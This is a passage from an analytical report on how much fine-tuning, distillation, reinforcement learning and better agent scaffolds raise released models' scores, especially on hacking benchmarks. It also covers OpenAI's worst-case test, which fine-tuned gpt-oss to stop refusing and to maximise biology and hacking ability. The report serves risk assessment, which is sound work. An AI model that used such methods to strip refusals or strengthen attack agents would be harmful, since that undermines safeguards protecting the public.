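The title's claim that Phind beat GPT-4 is weaker. GPT-4's 67% was OpenAI's figure from March, and the better of Phind's models beat it by about four problems, a difference that could be due to chance. The Decoder's *Fine-tuned Meta Code Llama outperforms GPT-4 in key benchmark* reports that the developers of WizardCoder, another Code Llama fine-tune, retested GPT-4 at the end of August and got 82%. WizardCoder scored 73.2%, about the same as GPT-3.5's 72.5% in the retest. An open model had improved a great deal, but it had beaten only GPT-4's March score.

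Phind used a procedure from OpenAI to check its training data for overlap with the test. The data is private, so outsiders couldn't repeat the check or find out whether a stronger model had written some of the solutions.

In September 2024, the developer of Reflection 70B, a fine-tune of Meta's Llama 3.1, announced scores that rivalled those of the best closed models, but other people who tested the model could not reproduce them. A fine-tuner who reports his own scores has an incentive to pick flattering settings. He may also make mistakes that nobody else can see, although anyone can rerun the test if the weights are downloadable.

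### Distilled reasoning, and what the teacher contributes

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, in January 2025. It also released several smaller models, which it had made by fine-tuning other companies' models, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, on reasoning that R1 had generated.

Other teams soon built on the distilled models. Luo, Tan and colleagues trained the smallest one, with 1.5 billion parameters, using reinforcement learning and called the result DeepScaleR. The training raised the model's single-attempt score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition from 28.8% to 43.1%. They noted that this beat OpenAI's o1-preview, which scored 40.0%.

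AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the gain is about four problems per attempt, and the lead over o1-preview is about one. Two attempts to reproduce the model scored 40.4% and 42.3%, so the training seems to work. The training is also quite specialised. According to *New coding model DeepScale*, a repost of the model's description, the roughly 40,000 training problems included AIME problems from 1984 to 2023. The average gain over five mathematics tests, including AIME, was about 8 points. A small model trained for one competition can match a much larger model on that competition without being nearly as useful for other tasks.

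The 14.3 points also exclude whatever the Qwen model had already gained from R1. Alibaba, DeepSeek, and Luo and colleagues each did part of the training that produced DeepScaleR's ability. Comparing DeepScaleR with the original Qwen model would therefore count R1's contribution as an ability hidden in Qwen.

Distillation can require very little data. In s1, another project of early 2025, researchers fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on just 1,000 problems, with reasoning written by one of Google's Gemini models. A model can't learn much new mathematics from so few problems, so it more likely learned to apply what it already knew by writing out long reasoning. This would fit Gudibande and colleagues' view of fine-tuning and the experiments with password-locked models described earlier.

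A distilled model can do roughly what its teacher can do and no more, as Gudibande and colleagues note for imitation, so distillation alone shouldn't create an ability that no existing model has. If the teacher is open or for sale, and other downloadable models would learn from it equally well, withholding one of those models changes little. But a teacher behind an API can refuse requests, and its owner can watch for misuse and close accounts. None of these controls apply once the same ability is in a downloaded file.

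### DeepSWE improves without a teacher

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks avoids much of this ambiguity. Together AI and the Agentica research team made DeepSWE by training Qwen3-32B to repair software, without examples from a stronger model. The agent got a reward of 1 if its patch passed a selection of the software's tests within five minutes, and 0 otherwise. In 200 training steps, its score on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified rose from 23% to 42.2%, a gain of about 96 tasks.

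Training used 4,500 tasks and took six days on 64 Nvidia H100 GPUs, or 9,216 GPU-hours. At $2 to $3 per GPU-hour, that would cost about $18,000 to $28,000, which many companies and universities could afford. This estimate excludes staff, the machines that ran the test environments, and failed experiments.

Together AI removed practice tasks from the same software projects as the benchmark, so the agent couldn't have practised on those projects. Qwen3 may have seen their code in pre-training, but that would have raised the 23% score too. The 42.2% score is an average over 16 runs, so luck in individual runs had little effect on it.

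The announcement leads with a higher figure, 59%. The team got it by letting the agent try each task 16 times and using other models to choose a patch. One of these models was trained to tell correct patches from incorrect ones, and another to write extra tests. At least one of the 16 patches was correct for 71% of the tasks. The untrained model scored 23% without repeated attempts or other models choosing its patches, so the comparable figure for the trained model is 42.2%.

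Together AI's team fine-tuned four versions of Qwen3-32B on runs by Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4, then applied reinforcement learning. None of the four had improved after 100 rounds. Training Qwen3 with its reasoning mode off also achieved little. Together AI cautions against drawing general conclusions from these failures, but the record is useful because teams rarely publish runs that didn't work.

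### Composer 2, a product built on Kimi K2.5

Cursor, a company that sells a programming editor, launched its own model, Composer 2, in March 2026 without saying what it was built on. According to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*, a developer noticed an internal name in Cursor's API responses that pointed to Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor confirmed this and acknowledged the omission. Willison (2026) reproduces a statement in which Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said the use was authorised. Without the developer's discovery, a large improvement to a released model might have passed for a new model, and there may be similar cases that nobody has traced.

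Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives scores for both models. Cursor first continued Kimi's pre-training on a large body of text, mostly code, then used reinforcement learning on programming tasks inside a copy of the harness that its customers use. The percentages for Kimi depend on who ran the test:

| Test | Kimi K2.5, run by Cursor | Kimi K2.5, reported by Moonshot | Composer 2, run by Cursor |
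|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | – | 61.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 |

On SWE-bench Multilingual, which tests code repair in several programming languages, Composer 2 scored 8.6 points higher than Kimi when both ran in Cursor's harness, but only 0.7 points higher than the score Moonshot reported for Kimi. Only Composer 2 had trained in Cursor's harness. Anyone who wanted the best repairs from Kimi would have used a setup that suited it, so on this test there was hardly any jump after release. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the gain is at least 10.9 points by either comparison.

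The largest gain, 25.3 points on CursorBench, is the hardest to assess. Cursor took the benchmark's tasks from its engineers' sessions with coding agents. The requests are short and vague, and the reference solutions change a median of 181 lines, compared with 7 to 10 on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Multilingual. Because the tasks are private, they are unlikely to have leaked into anyone's training data. But Cursor chose the tasks, ran the test, and trained Composer 2 to do what its users ask for, and outsiders can't check the result.

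*Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5, a successor that Cursor built from the same Kimi weights, ranked third on a coding-agent index run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. This is some independent evidence that Cursor's training can produce a strong agent, but the ranking doesn't measure how much that training improved on Kimi.

Composer 2 is also relevant to whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities, which Yue and colleagues' results had cast doubt on. Cursor reports that the average score and the best result from several attempts rose throughout reinforcement learning, and interprets this as the model learning to solve problems it could not solve before. Kimi had just had extra pre-training on code, which may have given reinforcement learning more to develop.

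Composer 2 cost far more than a $600 project. Particle.news cites a Cursor vice president, Lee Robinson, as saying that about a quarter of the final model's training compute went into the Kimi base. If so, Cursor used about three times as much compute as Moonshot had, a far higher ratio than was usual for the fine-tuning in Davidson and colleagues' survey. With Cursor's budget, an outsider could have trained a model of similar size from scratch, so Composer 2 is weak evidence of what an ordinary downloader could make of Kimi.

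### Gains compared

The next table sets out the more reliable comparisons, with scores in per cent.

| Fine-tune | Starting model | Test | Before | After | Odds multiplied by | Training material |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow imitation (Gudibande and colleagues) | LLaMA, 13 billion | Natural Questions | 20 | 27 | 1.5 | About 6,000 questions and answers |
| Phind | CodeLlama-34B | HumanEval | 48.8 | 67.6 | 2.2 | About 80,000 problems |
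| DeepScaleR | Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | AIME 2024 | 28.8 | 43.1 | 1.9 | About 40,000 problems |
| DeepSWE | Qwen3-32B | SWE-bench Verified | 23 | 42.2 | 2.4 | 4,500 tasks |
| Composer 2 | Kimi K2.5 | Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 61.7 | 1.8 | Code, then programming tasks |

The odds of success roughly doubled in most of these cases, although the projects differed enormously in cost. These cases don't establish a general rule, because the developers chose to publish these successes and trained for the kind of task on which they report the gain. The broad imitation models, which were not trained for a particular kind of task, stayed level or got worse.

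The gain from a fine-tune probably depends heavily on the training the original developer had already done. METR had trouble improving GPT-4 after OpenAI's post-training, and Composer 2 barely beat Moonshot's own score for Kimi on software repair, where Kimi was already good. Dangerous abilities could be an exception, because developers have little reason to train for them and some reason to train against them.

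### Persuasion

Political persuasion is one ability that developers may not have deliberately trained. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by Hackenburg and colleagues, reports experiments with post-training designed to make models more persuasive. For open-weight models, the baseline was the same model fine-tuned for open-ended conversation without persuasion training. This was a sensible baseline because a raw base model converses poorly, and comparing against one would have mixed the benefits of ordinary chat training with those of persuasion training.

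The researchers concluded that persuasion training can substantially increase persuasiveness. They also used a reward model, which picks the most promising of several candidate replies, on both open and closed models. They suggest that the reward model may help less on models that a leading developer has already post-trained, because those models' candidate replies are more alike. This technique doesn't require access to the underlying model's weights, so some of the risk from later persuasion training extends to closed models.

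### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI tried to anticipate such gains before it released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. Developers of earlier open-weight models had typically reported how often the models refused harmful requests, but refusal rates are a poor guide to the risks of a model that anyone can retrain. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore simulated an attacker in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* by fine-tuning the larger gpt-oss model, which has about 120 billion parameters, to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

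The researchers imagined an attacker who has technical expertise, good training software, relevant data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but can't train a comparable model from scratch. They relied mainly on reinforcement learning with OpenAI's internal tools. They made one version that only stopped refusing requests, and others with further training for each field. They compared these versions with other open-weight models and with OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below "High", the level of its Preparedness Framework that calls for stronger safeguards.

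In biology, scores rose substantially on many tests. On one set of written questions, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model scored above the experts' baseline of about 20%. A large part of that rise came from removing refusals, which the first section distinguished from a gain in ability. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the removal of refusals and to web browsing. The fine-tuned model was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even after training aimed at that task.

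The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the others. On four tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, it scored about the same as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1 with browsing.

The hacking scores barely improved. Training on 264 capture-the-flag tasks, in which an agent has to find a hidden string, raised the score on professional-level tasks only within the margin of error. In five simulated networks, every model scored 0% unless it got hints. Other methods, such as training on a stronger model's successful runs or having the model choose between possible next steps, added no more than four points. The researchers estimated from a fitted curve that reaching 75% on the professional tasks would take 367 attempts at each. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching public code for flaws, but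 an attacker trying them on a live system would risk being discovered.

They say the training helped little because gpt-oss had never refused these tasks and rarely gained anything from browsing. Most of its failures were general, such as waiting on slow commands or giving up too early, and OpenAI had already trained it extensively as an agent. The next section describes a hacking agent that did improve by training on its own runs.

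According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even with this fine-tuning the model did not reach High in either field.

### How good is the estimate?

OpenAI had a stake in the result, but the design is much more demanding than a test of the released model. Few attackers would have OpenAI's training tools or staff. Wallace and colleagues also put no such effort into the other open-weight models, whose true limits must be higher than the scores they used. The comparison therefore overstates how much gpt-oss added to what was already available.

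Other choices could have made the estimate too low. The agents had plain scaffolds with a browser or a terminal, and the researchers cite work in which more elaborate scaffolds did better at hacking. The training sets were small and uneven. They covered cryptography puzzles well but had no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. The researchers also did not continue pre-training on the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the original data, which could have added knowledge that reinforcement learning can't supply. Some evidence suggests that this would not have brought easy gains. OpenAI's o4-mini was trained on about twice as much biology material and did no better on biology tests than gpt-oss, once the researchers had trained it not to refuse.

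Composer 2 went through continued pre-training and then reinforcement learning, on a larger budget than OpenAI's threat model covers. A government or a large company might have that much money, but it could also train its own model, so the release of gpt-oss would make less difference to it.

An outside team could check the estimate by fine-tuning gpt-oss on a similar budget and running the same tests. It would have to start from the released weights, because OpenAI did not publish its fine-tuned versions. A higher score would count against the estimate as stated only if achieved on such a budget, because the estimate is for a particular kind of attacker using 2025 methods.

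Wallace and colleagues acknowledge a further weakness in the comparison with other open models. Each new release may be only slightly more capable than the last, and so pass a test of how much risk it adds, but a long enough series of such releases could still bring open-weight models to the High level.

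## 2024–2026: hacking benchmarks retested with better agents

OpenAI gained little from training gpt-oss on hacking tasks, but it had already trained the model extensively as an agent. In 2024, outsiders gave better tools and more attempts to released models that earlier testers had found poor at hacking. Without retraining, the models scored far higher on the same benchmarks.

### CyberSecEval 2 and its one-line answers

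In *CyberSecEval 2*, Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues at Meta (2024) published a collection of security tests for language models, partly to track progress in exploiting software flaws. A generator wrote small random programs and planted a flaw in each, so a model couldn't have memorised the tasks. The generator also produced an input that triggered each flaw, which proved that the task had a solution.

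The two relevant groups of tests cover buffer overflows and advanced memory corruption. A buffer overflow occurs when a program writes more data into a stretch of memory than fits, and the excess overwrites whatever lies next to it. In the buffer overflow tests, a model scored 0.5 for causing the overwriting and 1 for also leaving the right value in memory. The advanced memory corruption tests covered a wider range of flaws, and a model scored 1 for making the program crash.

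Most models scored zero on the buffer overflow tests, and GPT-4 Turbo (labelled "GPT-4" in the results) scored 0.05. Bhatt and colleagues concluded that language models in their present state were unlikely to disrupt attack or defence.

Glazunov and Brand (2024), two researchers at Project Zero, Google's vulnerability research team, thought the test was unrealistically hard because it gave the model an entire source file and required a single string as the answer, with no reasoning allowed. Human researchers form a hypothesis, try it, look at what the program did and try again. Forbidding written reasoning was also an odd choice in 2024, two years after step-by-step prompts had multiplied GPT-3's scores on word problems.

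### Project Naptime

Glazunov and Brand had been building a scaffold called Naptime, which lets a model look through source code, run Python scripts, and watch the program in a debugger. When the model reports success, separate software checks whether the program did what the task required. An attempt can take up to 16 steps.

Before trying Naptime on Meta's tests, they reran the original prompt themselves. Their buffer overflow scores:

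| Method | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, as reported by Meta | 0.02 | 0.05 | – | – |
| Original prompt, 1 attempt | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Original prompt, 20 attempts | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Naptime, 1 attempt | 0.04 | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| Naptime, 10 attempts | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.96 |
| Naptime, 20 attempts | 0.21 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.99 |

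GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 0.05 to 0.71 with one attempt and to 1.00 with ten. Extra attempts alone can't explain this, because twenty attempts with Meta's prompt reached only 0.20. Even 0.20 overstates how well the original method worked, because all the successes in those runs earned half marks for answers that happened to be about the right length. Glazunov and Brand expected the score to level off near 0.50 however often they repeated the test.

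GPT-3.5 Turbo barely gained. As with step-by-step prompting, a small model's result was a poor guide to how much larger models would improve. Glazunov and Brand think smaller models struggle with a scaffold that requires chaining several tools together. The prompt may also have been part of the problem. Meta's wording left out that the program had a vulnerability, and so did the Naptime prompt. When Glazunov and Brand added a sentence telling the model to find and exploit one, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score with twenty attempts rose from 0.26 to 0.72. They expected a similar effect on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

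The other headline result needs more discounting. Project Zero announced a rise from 0.24 to 0.76 on advanced memory corruption. But its own table gives GPT-4 Turbo's score in Meta's paper as 0.16, so the 0.24 presumably belongs to another model that Meta tested. Glazunov and Brand also noticed that many of the generated programs had a much easier solution that nobody had intended. The programs stopped with an error when they met a character other than a letter or digit, so a model could crash them without finding the planted flaw. They removed this shortcut and ran everything again. For GPT-4 Turbo:

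| Method | Tests as published | Shortcut removed |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, 1 attempt | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Original prompt with crash detector, 1 attempt | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Original prompt with crash detector, 20 attempts | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Naptime, 1 attempt | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Naptime, 20 attempts | 0.76 | 0.55 |

Adding the crash detector, a standard tool that reliably exposes memory errors, doubled GPT-4 Turbo's single-attempt score on the published tests. The score rose because the tests had been missing some crashes, not because the model had become better at finding flaws.

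With the shortcut removed and the detector in place, the original prompt scored 0.32 with twenty attempts and Naptime scored 0.55. This 23-point gain is a better estimate of what the agent added than the 52 points in the announcement. With one attempt, the gain was six points, and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored slightly lower with Naptime (0.22) than without it (0.27).

The buffer overflow result is one of the best-controlled jumps after release, because Meta had published a score for GPT-4 Turbo two months earlier, and Glazunov and Brand reproduced the old method on the same tests before trying the new one. The result corrected a score more than a judgement about danger. Glazunov and Brand wrote that substantial progress was still needed before such tools could affect their daily work. A benchmark task always contains a flaw in a small program, whereas security researchers spend much of their effort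 deciding where to look in a huge system.

### InterCode-CTF: from 29% to 95%

*InterCode* (Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2023) introduced a framework in which a model writes code and sees the result of running it before writing more. The paper suggested capture-the-flag tasks as an extension, and InterCode-CTF uses 100 of these from picoCTF, a practice platform for high-school students. GPT-4 solved 40 of them in 2023. In March 2024, Google DeepMind reported that its Gemini 1.0 model had solved 24 of 81 tasks, and suggested that its models' ability to exploit flaws was low.

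In December 2024, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues at Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, reported a score of 95% in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*. The paper compared this with DeepMind's 29% for Gemini 1.0, but the 95% came from OpenAI's GPT-4o with plans written by o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Because the models differ, the comparison doesn't show how much a better agent raises a given model's score.

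The task sets differ as well. Palisade dropped 15 tasks: twelve that needed internet resources no longer available, two that required looking at images, and one whose answer had since changed. These exclusions are reasonable, but they affect the percentages. GPT-4's 40 solved tasks are 40% of 100 but 47% of 85. If the dropped tasks counted as failures, Palisade's best agent would have scored 81%, still above the 72% scored by EnIGMA, a more elaborate agent that other researchers had published a few months earlier.

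Palisade's own runs allow much fairer comparisons, since all of these used the same 85 tasks:

| Agent | Model | Attempts per task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | GPT-4 | 1 | 40 |
| Basic | o1-preview | 1 | 49 |
| Basic | GPT-4o | 1 | 26 |
| Basic | GPT-4o | 10 | 43 |
| ReAct | GPT-4o | Not stated | About 71 |
| ReAct with a plan | GPT-4o | 5 | 79 |
| ReAct with a plan | GPT-4o, with o1-preview planning | 5 | 81 |

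The basic agent, from InterCode, allowed ten actions, showed the model only its last five, and cut the output of each command to 500 characters. GPT-4o did worse with it than the older GPT-4, which suggests that the agent was a poor fit for GPT-4o. In some runs, the model found the flag but ran out of turns before submitting it.

Turtayev and colleagues gave GPT-4o its full history and up to 3,500 characters of each output. They installed common security tools and used an OpenAI feature that forces replies into a valid format. In the ReAct agent, the model also wrote down a thought before each action. GPT-4o then solved 83% of the tasks, up from about 30% in one attempt with the basic agent. The paper doesn't say how many attempts the 83% took. If it took more than one, the fairer baseline is closer to the 50% that GPT-4o reached in ten attempts.

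The final agent had 30 turns per attempt, five attempts per task, and a plan from o1-preview partway through. To find out which parts mattered, Palisade changed one thing at a time, a procedure known as an ablation study:

| Change to the final agent | Tasks solved, out of 85 |
|---|---|
| None | 81 |
| GPT-4o writes the plan instead of o1-preview | 79 |
| No plan | 78 |
| No extra software packages | 78 |
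| Commands stopped after 10 seconds instead of 5 minutes | 78 |
| 10 turns instead of 30 | 77 |
| No enforced output format | 73 |
| GPT-4o-mini acts instead of GPT-4o | 71 |

Using o1-preview's plan instead of GPT-4o's own solved only two more tasks, a difference that could easily be chance. The cleanest measure of the jump is therefore GPT-4o working alone, which solved 79 tasks in five attempts with the better agent, compared with 43 in ten attempts with the basic one, though each attempt with the better agent could be longer.

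No single aid accounts for much of this improvement, except perhaps the output format. But one aid can substitute for another, so removing them one at a time probably understates their combined effect. For instance, a plan matters less to an agent that has five attempts. More elaborate methods didn't help. Tree of Thoughts, which explores several lines of action in parallel, solved no more tasks than the simpler agent. GPT-4o-mini with all the aids, including o1-preview's plans, solved far more tasks than o1-preview had with the basic agent, although GPT-4o-mini had five attempts instead of one.

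### Had the models seen the answers?

Turtayev and colleagues became suspicious of their own results when a stuck agent sometimes submitted flags from unrelated tasks. They asked an agent to submit flags without solving the tasks, and it got nine right. They considered seven of these straightforward, because the agent needed only a turn or two. In another case, an agent working on one task used a web address that belonged to a different task and found the other task's flag there. The address most likely came from training data.

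They concluded that the training data probably included part of the benchmark but that the improvement was real. Both conclusions seem right. GPT-4o's weights were the same in the weak and strong runs, so anything it remembered could have helped both. If the final agent solved all nine suspect tasks, excluding them leaves 72 of 76 solved, still 95%. But a better agent has more chances to use a half-remembered hint, and nobody can subtract that effect precisely.

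Some of the gain may also be specific to these tasks, because Palisade improved its agent over several weeks by reading logs from the same benchmark on which it reported the score. For example, it installed packages that the model had tried to use.

Work outside Palisade also supports the broad result. *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (2025) describes CTFAgent, which combines a model with retrieval of reference material. CTFAgent fully solved 19 of InterCode's 27 reverse-engineering tasks, which require working out what a program does. It solved 13 without retrieval, and a baseline agent solved 7.

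### OpenAI's own test of GPT-4o

The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI's safety report on the model, gives far lower scores for capture-the-flag tasks. OpenAI allowed ten attempts at each of 172 tasks, with up to 30 rounds of tool use per attempt. GPT-4o completed 19% of the high-school tasks, none of the university tasks and 1% of the professional ones. OpenAI rated the model's cybersecurity risk as low.

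Palisade argued that its 95% contradicts findings like OpenAI's 19%. But OpenAI's high-school tasks were probably harder than picoCTF's, or the model had seen fewer of them in training, so the gap doesn't show that OpenAI missed most of what its model could do at that level. Even Palisade's basic agent, which was limited to ten actions and severely shortened output, scored about 50% with GPT-4o in ten attempts. That agent was weaker than OpenAI's, so it shouldn't have scored more than twice as high on equally difficult tasks. Palisade also used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which may not be the version OpenAI tested.

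The results for o1-preview support the same conclusion. It solved 57% of Palisade's tasks in a single attempt with the basic agent. OpenAI's system card for o1 reports that o1-preview solved 50% of high-school tasks, 25% of university tasks and 16% of professional ones, in a test where o1 had twelve attempts per task and up to 60 rounds of tool use.

OpenAI's agent probably didn't bring out all of GPT-4o's hacking ability. The *GPT-4o System Card* mentions runs in which the model printed large files that filled its context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once. Palisade's cap on command output prevents this. Other failures, such as missing a key insight or sticking with an unsuccessful strategy, would be harder to fix with software. Running Palisade's agent on OpenAI's 172 tasks would show how large the elicitation gap was, which the picoCTF results can't do, especially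 for the professional tasks that matter most to a risk rating.

### Why automatic checking favours these gains

Success at a hacking task is usually easy to check, for example by seeing whether the flag is correct or whether a program crashes. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), a team based mainly at Princeton University, argue in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* that this makes hacking agents unusually easy to improve.

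With an automatic check, an agent can stop at its first correct answer, so repeated attempts give it the full pass@k score. Codex-S scored much lower when it had to choose among its programs without such a check.

Checking also helps within an attempt, because an agent that sees its input fail can adjust it. Between attempts, checking lets a developer train the model on its own successful runs, without a stronger model as a teacher, or try several scaffolds and keep the one that solves the most practice tasks. Essays and political arguments can't be checked this way, because someone has to judge each one.

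The advantage is largest when a failed attempt has no consequences. An attacker with a private copy of a program can try it thousands of times from the same starting point. A live website may lock an account after a few wrong passwords or block the sender. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues call such targets stateful because they retain the effects of earlier attempts. An attacker facing a stateful target has to improve the agent on practice targets first and may get only one try at the real one.

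### Five ways to improve an agent for less than $36

The Princeton team tested this with Qwen2.5-Coder, a 32-billion-parameter open-weight model from Alibaba. They allowed no help from a stronger model and no outside information, and they limited computing to eight hours on one Nvidia H100 GPU, which they priced at less than $36. They removed ten faulty tasks from InterCode-CTF and kept 54 for practice and 36 for testing, so unlike Palisade, they had test tasks on which nobody had tuned the agent.

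They varied five things:

- the number of attempts at a task
- the number of rounds of action within an attempt
- the prompt, which the model itself rewrote after reading its last failed attempt
- the model's weights, which they fine-tuned on the model's own successful runs
- the scaffold's workflow, for which the model proposed new versions

The unimproved agent solved 58% of the test tasks in one attempt with 20 rounds. The best method, rewriting the prompt after each failure, raised the score by more than 40% in relative terms, to over 81%. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues argue that a risk assessment should therefore account for the improvements an adversary could make on a small budget.

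Most of that gain can be achieved by simply repeating the attempt. Their failure counts show that, with the original prompt, the average number of unsolved tasks fell from 15.1 of 36 after one attempt to 11.5 after two, 8.9 after five and 7.0 after ten. Ten attempts therefore raise the score from 58% to about 81%, a relative gain of 39%. Rewriting the prompt over ten rounds left 6.7 tasks unsolved, only slightly fewer. The headline figure mainly compares one attempt with many, and it would not apply to a target that allows only one.

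The benefit of each extra attempt also shrinks. The researchers cite a formula from earlier work that often fits such results. With its constants written as positive numbers, it is

share solved ≈ exp(−a × k^(−b)),

where k is the number of attempts. The counts for one and ten attempts give values of about 0.54 for a and 0.40 for b. At 33 attempts, the most that the eight-hour budget allowed, the formula then predicts about 88%. Twenty-three more attempts would add seven points, compared with 23 points for the first nine extra attempts.

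Changes that help in a single attempt achieved less. The best workflows cut the average number of failures from 16.2 to about 13. Allowing more rounds helped up to about 40, after which the agent often repeated the same command until its time ran out.

The self-training result is harder to interpret. The team fine-tuned the model on 33 successful runs from the practice tasks and reported that, after five passes through that data, it did consistently better on the unseen test tasks. But in their failure analysis, the average was 16.2 failures per run before training and 16.8 after. Any gain in single attempts was small enough that variation between sets of runs could hide it. The contrast with gpt-oss, which barely improved after training on capture-the-flag tasks, is therefore less sharp than it first appears. Gathering the runs, training and testing took 7.1 of the eight GPU-hours, so an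 attacker with the same budget would do better to use those hours for more attempts.

With only 36 test tasks, one task is worth nearly three percentage points. The gains from more rounds were also very small on harder benchmarks. On 200 tasks from New York University's annual competition, the average run solved about five tasks with 10 rounds and about seven with 30. On Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from four other competitions, it solved two with 10 rounds and two and a half with 30. Extra effort helped most on high-school tasks, more than half of which the model could already solve.

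### GPT-5 and the claim of hidden power

The best-known claim of this kind about a newer model comes from XBOW, which sells an automated system for penetration testing (attacking a client's systems, at the client's request, to find their weaknesses). About a week after GPT-5's release in August 2025, de Moor and Ziegler (2025) wrote in *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5’s Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* that OpenAI's first assessment had shown modest abilities, but that the model had doubled the performance of XBOW's agent.

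XBOW, which has a product to sell, put GPT-5 into an agent that had previously used other models, and the agent did better. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, describes the company's chart as showing GPT-5 at about 85% on an internal benchmark, Claude Opus 4.1 at just under 60% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about 25%. To show hidden ability in GPT-5, XBOW would need to run it on the same tasks with a plain agent, but XBOW (2026) says it doesn't evaluate models in isolation. GPT-5 may well have an elicitation gap, but "doubled" doesn't measure it because it compares GPT-5 with other models.

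Irregular, a security company that tested GPT-5 with OpenAI, found it smarter than earlier models but not a dependable tool for attacks. Palisade then tried it in live competitions (Reworr, Petrov and Volkov, 2025, *GPT-5 at CTFs*), either pasting challenges into ChatGPT with a short prompt or using Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. GPT-5 finished 25th of 368 teams in the strongest competition, ahead of 93%, and beat about 90% of teams in two others. The organisers had written the challenges for the events, so the model could hardly have memorised them.

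This was impressive for a released model without a special scaffold, but it isn't a measured jump, because nobody had published an earlier GPT-5 score on those challenges. GPT-5 solved ten challenges across all three events, and the ranking counts only teams that solved at least one. When ChatGPT gave a wrong solution, a person showed it the error message. Reworr and colleagues wrote that AI still needed scaffolding and human guidance to carry out a complete operation, which is compatible with Irregular's judgement.

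OpenAI's own capture-the-flag scores rose much more that autumn, from 27% with GPT-5 in August to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. Because the scores come from different models, the 49-point rise can't be credited to better testing of GPT-5. But an evaluator who spent those three months improving an agent for GPT-5 might have found that the new model made the work largely irrelevant.

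### Closer to real targets

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) describes trials on a real network, which is a harder test of scaffolds than a capture-the-flag puzzle. Several of the agents, including Codex and the researchers' own ARTEMIS, ran on GPT-5, and the researchers attribute the differences between them to scaffolding. However, some of the differences reflect the model's willingness to attack rather than its skill, because an agent called MAPTA refused while ARTEMIS, using the same model, did not.

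*PACEbench* (2025) found little hacking ability on tasks designed to resemble real attacks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, with a score of 0.241, and every model scored zero when an up-to-date firewall protected the target. The zeros apply to models from early 2025 or earlier. The researchers also used only a single agent of their own, so, as with Meta's 0.05, the same models might score higher with a better agent. They list limited context windows and safety training among the possible reasons for the low scores.

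Newer benchmarks measure the scaffold as well as the model. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) pairs models with four scaffolds and limits runs to $10 and 90 minutes, so readers can see how much effort went into a score. The models struggled mainly with finding the flaws, the step that Glazunov and Brand thought the 2024 tests left out, rather than with repairing them. *SWE-Test* (2026) scores each model and scaffold as one configuration and tests how much the choice of scaffold changes the result. In one configuration, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max passed 55% of the tasks with feedback and 50% without. That gain is much smaller than the one GPT-4 Turbo made on buffer overflows with similar help, although the tasks are different and a single pair of figures can't establish a trend.

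## 2024–2026: search-and-check systems on mathematics and puzzles

From 2024 onwards, researchers got much higher scores from released models on mathematical proofs and abstract puzzles by having them write many candidate answers, then checking the candidates with a program or with the same model given a different prompt. Proofs are harder to check than hacking tasks, where an agent gets a clear signal when it submits the right flag, because someone has to read a proof line by line and look for gaps.

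### Draft, grade, revise

Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, describe a procedure for proofs:

1. The model writes a solution. The prompt stresses rigour and tells it to report partial results instead of guessing.
2. The model reviews and improves its draft.
3. The same model, now prompted as a strict grader, goes through the solution and lists its faults. A critical error is a false or illogical step. A justification gap is a claim that may be true but lacks a full argument.
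4. Optionally, the model rereads the list and removes complaints that are mistaken.
5. The model revises the solution using the list, and the grading starts again.
6. The software accepts a solution that passes five gradings and rejects one whose serious faults keep coming back.

Part of the benefit comes from more computation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the Google model Huang and Yang started with, can use at most 32,768 reasoning tokens per reply, and it used nearly all of them on almost every first draft. At each later step, it can use up to that many again.

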